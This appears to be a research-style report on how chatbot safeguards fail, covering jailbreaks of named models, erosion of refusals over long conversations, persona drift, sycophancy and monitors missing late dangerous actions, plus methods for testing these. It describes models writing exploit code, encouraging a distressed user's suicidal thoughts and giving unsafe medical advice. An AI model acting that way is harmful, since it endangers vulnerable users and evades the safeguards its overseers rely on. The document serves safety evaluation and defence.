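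The Astra search still found new jailbreaks that got the model to help turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private testing organizations also attacked the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These testers could see which layer had blocked an attempt, an advantage ordinary users lack.

Even in the best-protected subjects, some requests get past a chatbot's safeguards without repeated prompting. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave Astra biology requests that it thought a chatbot should refuse. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers to the rest were not necessarily dangerous, since SecureBio had found that the earlier model's answers varied considerably in risk.

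The hours an expert needs to jailbreak a chatbot are a poor guide to how long a fifteen-year-old would take. The expert is looking for a method that works on a whole class of requests, usually one the developer has worked hard to protect. The teenager may need only one answer, on a subject for which neither UK AISI nor OpenAI has published a comparable time. Testers have to measure the teenager's time directly, using simulated novices.

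### The bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026

The best-known recent case is a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic released with much stronger safeguards against use in hacking than Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model. Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within days".

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Their report prompted the government order that took Fable 5 offline. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. If so, this was a case of claiming a legitimate purpose, and the purpose may well have been genuine.

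Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass had not given access to any new abilities. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, and several of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. The company had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It said the technique had got some requests within that margin past the filters, but had not given access to the dangerous abilities the margin was meant to protect.

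The comparison with weaker models is the right check and a persuasive one, but the safeguard still failed. Fable 5 produced something its filters were meant to block, so the technique is a jailbreak by any definition based on effect, though apparently a minor one.

Anthropic's new classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique, but that figure is also an average. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 70 tries, although Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help with an attack. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did.

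The company's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to a technique that takes an attacker no further than existing tools, whatever its other features. The Amazon technique would presumably get that rating. A jailbreak also scores lower for ease of use if it needs skilled prompting and many retries. The need for skill is a real obstacle, but retries are a weak one because a program can make 50 attempts unattended. A better reason to count retries is that they leave records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks and shut down attacks.

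Anthropic's reply to Pliny's separate jailbreak claim that month is more relevant to consumer chatbots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, and called this a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. Anthropic's strongest protections against the most dangerous uses are classifiers that run separately, so they stay in place when a user gets past a refusal. That is a reasonable answer for hacking and weapons, but on a subject without an equally strong classifier, a user who talks the model out of refusing has already got past the main safeguard.

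## Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This could happen even if the user isn't trying to bypass the safeguards.

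OpenAI did not say how often this happened, how many messages it took, which models it affected or what caused it. The word "degrade" can mislead, because chatting with a model does not change its weights. The only differences between turn 2 and turn 200 are the text the model works from and the number of chances it has had to fail.

### More turns, more chances

The simplest explanation is that longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its safeguards don't weaken. Suppose each reply independently has a 2% chance of being unsafe. The safe-response rate, which is the share of replies at a given point that are safe, would stay at 98% from the first reply to the hundredth, but about 87% of chats with 100 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. A tester who counts failed chats would therefore see safety decline steeply as chats get longer, even though the safe-response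 rate at each turn is constant.

Some results that researchers have interpreted as erosion fit this account. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated jailbreaking system, reports a success rate of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes part of the difference to erosion of the model's defences. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may outperform another because of "simply a larger search budget".

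Extra turns also help a user find wording that works. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful multi-turn jailbreaks, deleted the earliest user messages and sent the rest in a new chat, where the model wrote fresh replies. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, about half of the user's messages were enough, on average, to get as far as the original attack. The remaining messages still mattered, but the model did not need to see the deleted ones, which may have helped the attacker work out what to ask. The measure is biased towards short histories because it uses the shortest one that worked, and each replay depends partly on luck.

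Studies that end each chat at the first success can make long chats look safer. In *PsychoPass* (2026), successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight, so the longest chats were mostly failed attacks.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) scored every reply, including those after the first failure, and found that the safe-response rate kept falling. If every reply carried the same risk of failure, the rate would stay flat. The chance of a first failure may rise as the chat grows, or it may stay constant while each failure makes later ones more likely. For example, if chats had a constant 2% chance of a first failure at each reply and never recovered, the safe-response rate would fall to 36% by the fiftieth reply.

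To separate these possibilities, a tester can measure the chance of a first failure at each turn, counting only chats that have not yet failed. A rise would be strong evidence of erosion, because this chance tends to fall on its own as the easiest requests drop out. In the earlier example, half the requests never make the model fail, and the other half do so 4% of the time. The average chance of a first failure starts at 2% and is below 0.5% after 50 attempts, although the model has not changed.

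The same effect may explain a finding in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which analysed almost 37,000 turns from nine models. Abrupt changes of subject made inconsistent answers much more likely, but gradual change that built up over a conversation seemed to make them less likely. The conversations that lasted long enough to accumulate such change may have been those in which the model was already less prone to inconsistency.

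### The chatbot's own earlier replies

Failures could persist because the model's earlier answers are part of the input it uses to write the next one. Once a chatbot has granted part of a request, granting the rest is a natural continuation of the transcript. The model can also treat its earlier replies as examples and continue their pattern, an ability that many-shot jailbreaks exploit. Both mechanisms should also work in reverse, so a long record of refusals ought to make a chatbot safer.

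*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) put AI agents under workplace pressure for two turns and found that the first turn could make them more or less likely to follow the rules in the second. A DeepSeek model resisted in the second turn 25% of the time if the first had contained no pressure, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted a manager's verbal pressure. A Kimi model that had broken a rule corrected itself after a neutral question 62% of the time, but only 20% of the time if an employee's argument about cost had led to the violation. Selection may account for part of this, because a model that resists strong pressure in a given run was probably already inclined to resist in that run.

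In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken chatbots, models followed early instructions at least as well in longer conversations as in shorter ones. The researchers had filled the history with replies that obeyed the instructions, and they think the models imitated them. A similar experiment could test whether safeguards weaken because chatbots imitate their own unsafe replies. Researchers would keep the user's messages the same and replace the chatbot's earlier replies with either safe or unsafe ones. If the next answer were equally safe in both cases, the earlier replies could not be the cause.

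*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same 60 requests after different openings. Each request was for a negative opinion about a type of institution, which models often decline to give but which isn't dangerous. After one harmless question on the same topic, all nine models complied less often than when asked directly, by an average of 17.8 percentage points.

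The effect of an earlier refusal depended on the model. After refusing a more extreme version of the request, Claude Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. When the request was for something usable, such as instructions or code, first refusing a larger version did not significantly raise compliance in any model. Two-turn chats are weak evidence about how chatbots behave at turn 200, but these results show that an additional turn does not always make a chatbot more compliant.

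Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, argues that "refusal inertia" makes chatbots look more resistant in a continuing chat than they are, though the experiment does not establish this. Cai's simulated attackers got one model to state nearly all of 50 false facts within eight fresh attempts per fact, but Cai ran no comparison in which the model kept its earlier refusals.

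In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pressed models for five turns to write essays against the scientific consensus. Models commonly wrote the essay at turn 2 or 3, then retracted or softened it by turn 5. A tester who scored only the last reply would miss those failures.

### Instructions far back in the text

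The instructions in a chatbot's system prompt come at the start of its input. When choosing each new token, the model gives some earlier tokens more weight than others, a process called attention. As the conversation grows, the model spreads that weight over more text, and the instructions may lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this explanation to a 2024 study that found models following their instructions less closely within eight rounds of conversation.

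The best recent evidence comes from *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. In the simplest version, the user gave one instruction about style or format in the first message and then asked everyday questions. The models' success at following the instruction fell by an average of 26% between the first reply and the last. When the user replaced the instruction, even at turn 41, the models followed the new one about as well as they had followed the original at the start.

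That recovery is much easier to explain if an old instruction loses influence than if the length of a chat degrades everything the model does. Length still seemed to have some effect, because performance often fell faster after a replacement than at the beginning.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Drift No More?*, that reminders helped. They measured how far the predictions of three open-weight models diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference model. The gap levelled off instead of growing without limit, and restating the user's goal reduced it. The tests were short, and the most tightly controlled one had only eight turns. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns, and no consistent decline as an instruction got further back in the conversation. The loss may be too small to detect over so few turns, or may affect only some models and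 kinds of instruction.

This applies only to instructions written in the conversation. A refusal the model learned in training is not part of that text, so it does not get further away as the conversation grows. Fading instructions can therefore explain only the loss of protection added by a system prompt, such as Anthropic's fix for self-harm conversations on claude.ai, and that is the kind of protection to test at turn 100.

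### Training on short exchanges

Trained refusals could also weaken if the training examples are mainly single requests or brief exchanges, because a request at the end of a long chat is unlike the cases the model learned from.

*DIAL* (2026) offers the most direct support because it changed the training data and little else. Its method adjusts how strongly a model expresses a chosen concept, and the effect normally weakened over ten turns. Adding one to four unrelated earlier turns to half of the training requests kept the effect's score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 without them. The experiment did not involve refusals, but a developer could try the same change in safety training.

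*IHBench* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It found that 24 of 26 voice-model configurations got worse at their tasks as the conversation went on. Open-weight models declined fastest. Short training examples could explain their faster decline, but so could model size.

If unfamiliar length alone weakened refusals, harmless filler should weaken them too. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of other text to the same harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but to about half its original rate according to the results section.

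These were tasks for AI agents using tools, and the filler in the main comparison was random tokens, so the setting was very different from a teenager's chat. Still, the results are evidence against a general rule that length makes models less safe. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) likewise found that Claude Haiku refused to answer 0% of questions with a false premise at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000.

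A chatbot can refuse more often without having better safeguards. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and several models also became much worse at harmless tasks. A chatbot that stops answering because it has lost track of the question, rather than because it has detected danger, could just as easily fail to offer help to someone who needs it.

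### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *FIGS* (2026) tests for it over five user turns. The first reply accounted for 6% of the failures and the last for 31%. If the risk had been constant, each reply would have accounted for about 20% of them. The failures also became more serious.

However, the simulated users in that test became more insistent, flattering and open about themselves as the chat went on, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure. *Prompt Design at Scale* lengthened the text instead, and sycophancy stayed flat. Together the two results suggest that the content of the user's messages matters more than the length of the conversation.

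In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns, with most of the drop between the first and second. Three turns are too few for the model's instructions to have lost much influence or for the conversation to be unlike those it was trained on.

Models also react differently to sustained misinformation. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), Qwen2.5 became slightly less accurate as a misleading conversation grew, and it answered "I don't know" less often. DeepSeek's accuracy stayed steady, and it gave that answer more often. Most earlier sycophancy tests used only a few turns. *SPINE* (2026) uses up to 25, and each challenge responds to the model's last reply. This is closer to how a persistent user behaves, but separating the effect of pressure from that of length would require a comparison with 25 neutral turns.

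### Drift into another character

Developers train a model to write as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as almost anyone else. According to one view, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the role is unstable because training only partly defines the assistant's character, and the model fills the gaps with patterns from the rest of its training data.

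In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside three open-weight models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 characters and while it answered as itself. They used the difference between the two averages to measure how assistant-like the activity was during any reply. Simulated users then held 100 chats on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per chat. The models' activity stayed assistant-like when they helped with code or writing, but became less so in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

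When the researchers gave a model a role and then asked a harmful question, roles further from the assistant tended to produce more harmful answers. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and the character also mattered. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at a similar distance. The researchers then tested the effect of keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range for an assistant, which gives better evidence of a cause than the correlation does. Harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general ability.

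In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, although the user had not asked it to play a character. Similarly, an hour of emotional conversation with Carla, the grieving reader in the bookshop example, could take a chatbot out of its role even if she never tried to jailbreak it.

However, a reply's position on the scale depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on the previous reply's position, so the drift did not simply accumulate over the conversation. An emotional conversation seems to keep the model away from its usual role because the user keeps sending emotional messages. If so, a practical question should bring the model back, and a long chat about spreadsheets should be fairly safe. It would count against this explanation if harmful replies were as common in long spreadsheet chats as in emotional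 ones.

### Filters that score one message at a time

A filter that scores each message separately misses harm that is spread over several messages, and a long chat offers more opportunity for such harm. The filter itself treats message 200 the same way as message 1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated checks for signs of danger that emerge only when a conversation is viewed as a whole. This explanation would be wrong if a filter that scored whole conversations caught no more harm than one that scored single messages.

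A model that monitors a chat may have the same trouble with length as the chatbot it monitors, even if it reads the whole conversation. According to SAN's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Anthropic researchers found in 2026 that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came late in a long interaction.

### What each account predicts

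Safeguards can weaken for several reasons in the same chat, and most of these would make the rate of safe responses fall. A tester can tell them apart only by changing one thing about the conversation and repeating the final request.

| Account | Safe-response rate as the chat grows | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances, no erosion | Flat, if the requests stay equally difficult | Ask the final request in a new chat; the result should be the same |
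| Training on short exchanges | Falls even if the earlier turns are harmless | Add harmless turns before the request |
| Earlier concessions | Falls as more chats have a first failure; steady in chats without one | Replace the first unsafe reply with a refusal |
| Fading instructions | Falls as the instruction recedes | Repeat the instruction just before the request |
| Examples in the chat | Falls after unsafe replies and rises after safe ones | Replace all the earlier replies, keeping the user's messages |
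| Sycophancy | Falls as the user applies pressure | Keep the same number of turns but remove the pressure |
| Drift into a character | Falls in emotional or philosophical chats, much less in practical ones | Insert a practical task before the request |
| Single-message filters | Falls for the whole product when harm is spread over several messages | Score the conversation as a whole |

Existing experiments support explanations based on a chat's content more than explanations based on length alone. OpenAI's example is consistent with this, since it describes a person in distress rather than a long chat about a harmless topic.

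### Whether newer models still weaken

OpenAI's published results only partly show how well safeguards hold up in long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test chats about suicide and self-harm, but didn't give the starting rate. If the rate rose to one and a half times its starting level, it started at 67% or lower, in tests that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. The system card for GPT-5.6, released that July, covers multi-turn jailbreaks but reports a worst-case score, which cannot show whether the risk rose from turn to turn.

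The same document describes a method that could answer the question. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply, and estimated how often the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. For example, OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It grouped these results by type of content. Grouping them by conversation length within each type would show how the risk varies with length in real conversations.

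Wei and colleagues ran two kinds of automated attack on six models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for five turns, then gave the unsuccessful attacks five more. Their figures allow a rough comparison of the two halves. One kind of attack succeeded on 13.8% of requests to GPT-5.6 Luna in the first five turns and on about 9.5% of the remaining requests in the next five. The success rate was lower in the second half for ten of the 12 combinations of model and attack, and about the same for the other two.

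The risk of a first failure did not visibly rise over ten turns. The loss of the easiest requests after turn 5 could hide some erosion of the safeguards, and these results cannot be extended to turn 100. They do suggest that many failures in short multi-turn tests come from additional chances to fail.

Newer models also seem better at following instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost no more than 12% over 50 turns in the simplest SEQUOR test, less than half the average loss. Of the models compared in *IHBench*, only GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2 did not get worse as conversations went on. Neither test involved harmful requests, so a developer would need to repeat them with safety instructions before relying on the improvement.

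### Summaries, memory and new chats

When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, some products summarize the older part. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, told SAN that such a summary could preserve odd behaviour, especially the user's preferences for how the chatbot treats them. A summary that kept those preferences but dropped an early mention of the user's age would be worse than no summary.

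*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that compressing a model's input substantially weakened its refusals of harmful requests. It tested methods that turn text into compact numerical codes rather than written summaries, so the effect could be smaller or absent in a consumer chatbot that summarizes long chats. Testers should still continue some chats until after the product starts summarizing.

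Starting a new chat removes the old transcript, including its concessions and examples, and puts the system prompt close to the latest message again. A user who has gradually persuaded a chatbot to comply should therefore lose most of that progress. But the chatbot also loses any warning signs from the old chat, unless something like OpenAI's safety summaries carries them over.

Memory could in principle carry some of the weakness into a new chat. If it stores a claimed profession, an agreed role or a preference for blunt answers, the new chat starts with part of the context that made the old one risky. To measure this, a tester can finish a long chat and then make the same request in two new chats, one with memory on and one with it off.

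## How to test a chatbot over a long conversation

To test whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken over a long conversation, testers have to measure its replies throughout, then check whether the conversation's length explains any change. The procedure is the same for a consumer app and a model accessed through the API, but testers should use the version they want to draw conclusions about.

### Setting up the conversations

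The tester begins by choosing which harms to test for and writing down what counts as an unsafe reply. A refusal is normally safe when a user asks for help with a weapon, but a bare refusal to someone who is suicidal may leave them without help. For that subject, the tester should also write down what a good reply contains.

Testers also need a rule for scoring partial answers before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose the scoring that gives the headline figure they want. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, gave eight models 500 scenarios in which a seriously ill user plans to treat themselves and asks about medication. A reply counted as unsafe if it made the plan easier to carry out, for example by recommending a drug or a dose, even if it also told the user to see a doctor. Replies that gave relevant information without going that far had their own category. Counting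 those as unsafe would have raised the share of conversations with a failure from 71.6% to 78.7%.

A test should not count a reply as safe just because the chatbot recognized the danger. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between suicidal users and chatbots and checked the replies for nine harmful and seven protective behaviours. Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85.0% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of all its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

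A test at only one level of severity would also miss how a chatbot's behavior changes as the user's situation gets worse. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3.

Next, the tester chooses who will play the user. A script sends the same messages to every chatbot, which makes comparisons fair, but it cannot adapt when a reply changes the direction of the conversation. A simulated user, played by another model, can adapt, but the results then depend on which model plays it. For *CompanionSafe* (2026), Liao, Li and colleagues compared several models in the role of the user and chose Gemini 3.8 Flash, which drew out the most failures. Choosing a model this way helps testers find weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary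 users encounter them.

The simulated user may also have safeguards. Gemini's filters ended some of the *CompanionSafe* conversations early, and the researchers left these out of their failure rates. If the most dangerous conversations were the most likely to end this way, the chatbots look safer than they are. Testers should report how many conversations the filters cut short.

Human testers are the most realistic, but having them repeat a 50-reply conversation hundreds of times would be expensive. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reused messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. The wording is authentic, but the later messages responded to ChatGPT's replies rather than those of the chatbot under test. A practical compromise is to use simulated users for most of the testing and have people read a sample of the conversations to check that the simulated users behave plausibly.

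The tester should fix the length in advance and continue every conversation to the end, even after a failure. Real users decide when to leave partly based on the answers they get. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) therefore calls conversation depth "endogenous", meaning that the conversation itself helps determine it. Comparing short and long real chats partly means comparing users who got what they wanted with users who did not.

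Stating the length as a number of chatbot replies is safest, since "20 turns" can mean 10 replies or 20. Liao, Lim and colleagues chose 20 turns after running pilot conversations of 10 to 30 turns, most of which had converged by about turn 15. Conversations could also appear to converge because the simulated user has started repeating itself, so an early plateau does not prove that a longer test is unnecessary.

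Short and long conversations run in separate batches can also differ in how they start. *CompanionSafe* used new conversations for each of four lengths. On average, 9.8% of the one-reply conversations failed, but only about 5% of the seven-reply conversations failed at the first reply, judging by the published totals. The simulated user seems to have opened more gently when it had more turns. Running every conversation to full length and taking the early results from the same conversations avoids this problem.

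Finally, the tester repeats each conversation with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random choices. Consumer apps do not normally let users set a seed, but starting new chats with memory off serves the same purpose. Even if 100 independent conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Repeating one request many times gives a precise answer about that request only. Jamil and Schmitt therefore resampled whole scenarios when calculating their margins of error, so that repeated results from a few unusual scenarios would not be counted as hundreds of independent results. They also reran their test with consistent settings for all the models, which changed several of the failure rates, especially Grok 4.3's.

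### Labelling and reporting

The judge, whether a person or a model, should label every reply and see the conversation up to that point. A question about the usual dose of an antibiotic may look harmless until the judge knows that the user has a spreading infection and refuses to see a doctor.

The report should then give the safe-response rate at each turn and the share of conversations with any failure. Jamil and Schmitt's results show why both are necessary. Across the eight models, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. But 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply, more than at any single turn, because some chatbots became cautious again only after they had given the user dangerous advice.

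A third way to analyze the same data is to measure the chance of a first failure at each reply, which the previous section recommended as a test for erosion. Among conversations with a fully safe first reply, 53.7% became unsafe at the second. Of those that had not, about 17% became unsafe at the third. The risk jumped when the user stopped asking directly and presented the request as, for example, a general question or one about what other patients take. It then fell, probably because the most vulnerable scenarios had already failed. Safety therefore did not decline smoothly with length in these conversations.

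For longer tests, a survival curve shows the share of conversations that have had no failure by each turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports this curve up to turn 8, along with the share of conversations that fail at the final turn.

### Two controls

These figures show when a chatbot fails, but not whether the length of the conversation caused the failure. To find out, the tester also needs to make the same final request in a fresh chat and after a harmless chat as long as the original. The invented results below show how the comparison works.

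| Where the tester makes the final request | Unsafe replies, chatbot A | Unsafe replies, chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh chat | 3% | 3% |
| After 50 harmless replies | 4% | 25% |
| At the end of the test conversation | 30% | 30% |

Without the controls, the two chatbots would look the same. Length has almost no effect on chatbot A, which fails because of what the user or the chatbot said earlier. Chatbot B becomes much less safe after any long conversation, so its developer should look at how the model handles long input. If the failure rate in a fresh chat were also 30%, the request itself would be the problem.

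A tester can move a request to a fresh chat only if it makes sense on its own. In about half of the commercial conversations analysed in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, part of what the user wanted appeared only in earlier messages. If the final message is "and for someone my size?", the tester has to write out the full question and use that version in all three conditions.

The harmless chat should match the original in both amount of text and number of messages. Its subject can also affect the result. Jordan found that asking one harmless question on the same topic first made nine models less compliant. Jordan also tried starting with an unrelated request that the model refused, which lowered compliance with the next request in seven models and raised it in the two largest Claude Opus models. Jordan notes that separating the effect of the refusal from that of the change of subject would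 require also testing an unrelated question that the model answers. Testers can avoid this problem by running two harmless chats, one on the subject of the final request and one on a different subject.

Researchers have already used controls of this kind to separate the effects of length and content in tests of factual accuracy. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured the effect that pressure to accept a wrong answer still had on models after they were told to answer factually. The effect was 0.303 after pressure and −0.007 after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. Safeguards may behave differently, and Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding alone raised refusal rates in some models and lowered them in others. Testers therefore need to run the control for each chatbot.

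*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) offers a good model for such a test. It gave eight models 150 requests related to hacking, each in an empty chat and at the end of invented five-message conversations, and compared the answers. In some of these conversations the assistant had accepted earlier requests, and in others it had refused them. A smaller test with 20 requests matched the length of the accepting and refusing answers and added an unrelated conversation.

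*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a stricter control that replaces the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length. This is a version of the reply-swapping experiment suggested in the previous section. It requires an interface that lets the tester write both sides of the conversation, which consumer apps generally do not provide.

The effect of conversation history on attacks can vary greatly between models. In tests of commercial models from 2025, *Automating Deception* (2025) found that adding the history made attacks far more successful on one model, had almost no effect on another and sometimes made them less successful.

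### A worked example to the 51st reply

Salmani and Lewis ran one of the longest published tests. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, whose weights anyone can download. They tested each model with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A simulated user kept pursuing the same goal, and a judge model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

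They measured length as depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is depth 0, the first reply is depth 1, and the simulated user's next message is depth 2. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply, and depth 101 is the 51st.

In the short version of the test, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request. The simulated user wrote two responses to each reply, and both sides kept branching this way until depth 11, which produced 2¹¹, or 2,048, paths through one tree of conversations. Salmani and Lewis built ten trees for each combination of model and request, using a different seed for each tree.

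A conversation tree of depth 101 would have too many branches to manage, so the long version used single conversations instead. It ran 50 conversations from each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 for each model and request.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 (6th reply) | Safe at depth 101 (51st reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
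| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The average safe-response rate fell by about 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by about 19 more over the next 45 replies. A ten-reply test would have shown most of the decline in these models, but not its full extent.

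The last column gives a minimum for the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which the paper does not report. If only 15% of replies were safe at depth 101, at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe reply. For the combination with the best final result, the minimum is 56%.

The starting figures are less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Each tree contains only two first replies, so ten trees provide 20 for each combination of model and request. Twenty safe replies out of 20 are compatible with a true safe-reply rate as low as about 86%. The 2,048 replies at the bottom of a tree are not independent, because they all descend from the same two first replies. Even so, a fall from nearly 100% to about 50% in every combination is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

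The cause of the fall is much less clear. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone was responsible, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all changed together. They call the result safety degradation under sustained persistence. The first reply shows how each model handled the opening request in a fresh chat, but the simulated user's later messages may have been harder to refuse. Without the two controls, the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

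The researchers checked whether the simulated user had become more openly harmful. Llama Guard rated more of the user's messages as safe as the conversations went on, while the model's replies got worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation affected the replies. The authors acknowledge that this evidence is weak, since a user can request the next part of a harmful answer in a message that looks harmless.

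Each model also played both the user and the assistant, so a more capable model faced a more capable attacker. A model that tended to avoid writing manipulative messages may have faced a milder attacker. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the three models, though it was not meant to rank them.

The test included no consumer products, so it left out the other safeguards that a product like ChatGPT adds around its model. Neither request concerned self-harm. The results show that a model with an excellent first reply can become unsafe under persistent pressure, but they do not provide a failure rate for any chatbot that a teenager is likely to use.

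The remaining weakness is the judge. Salmani and Lewis used only one judge, did not check its labels against human labels, and warn that the increasingly hostile conversation around a reply could affect how the judge labels it.

### How judge errors change the result

The long conversations in that experiment produced 765,000 replies, too many for people to read. Most large tests depend on judge models for the same reason, and even a small error rate in a judge can have large effects.

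Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. The tester reports an unsafe rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are safe.

The effect is much worse when measuring the share of conversations with at least one failure. If that judge's mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to fail in about 92% of conversations with 50 replies, because the judge would wrongly flag at least one reply in each of them.

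A judge's errors can also make a chatbot's safeguards appear to weaken. If the judge's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 15% on long transcripts, the reported unsafe rate would rise from 6.7% to 16.5% even if the chatbot's behavior didn't change.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to unsafe replies, it is:

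true unsafe rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) gives 2%. To find the two rates used in this correction, people label a sample of replies that the judge has also labelled. The detection rate is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies that it flags.

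The sample needs to be large when failures are rare. By Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, 200 human-labelled safe replies would leave the 2% estimate uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to one point would take about 2,400. It is usually easier to have people read every reply the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

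An LLM judge's error rates on one chatbot's replies may be wrong for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and corrected both scores with the same error rates. The corrected scores put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. A tester therefore needs separate human labels for each chatbot and, in a long test, for early and late replies.

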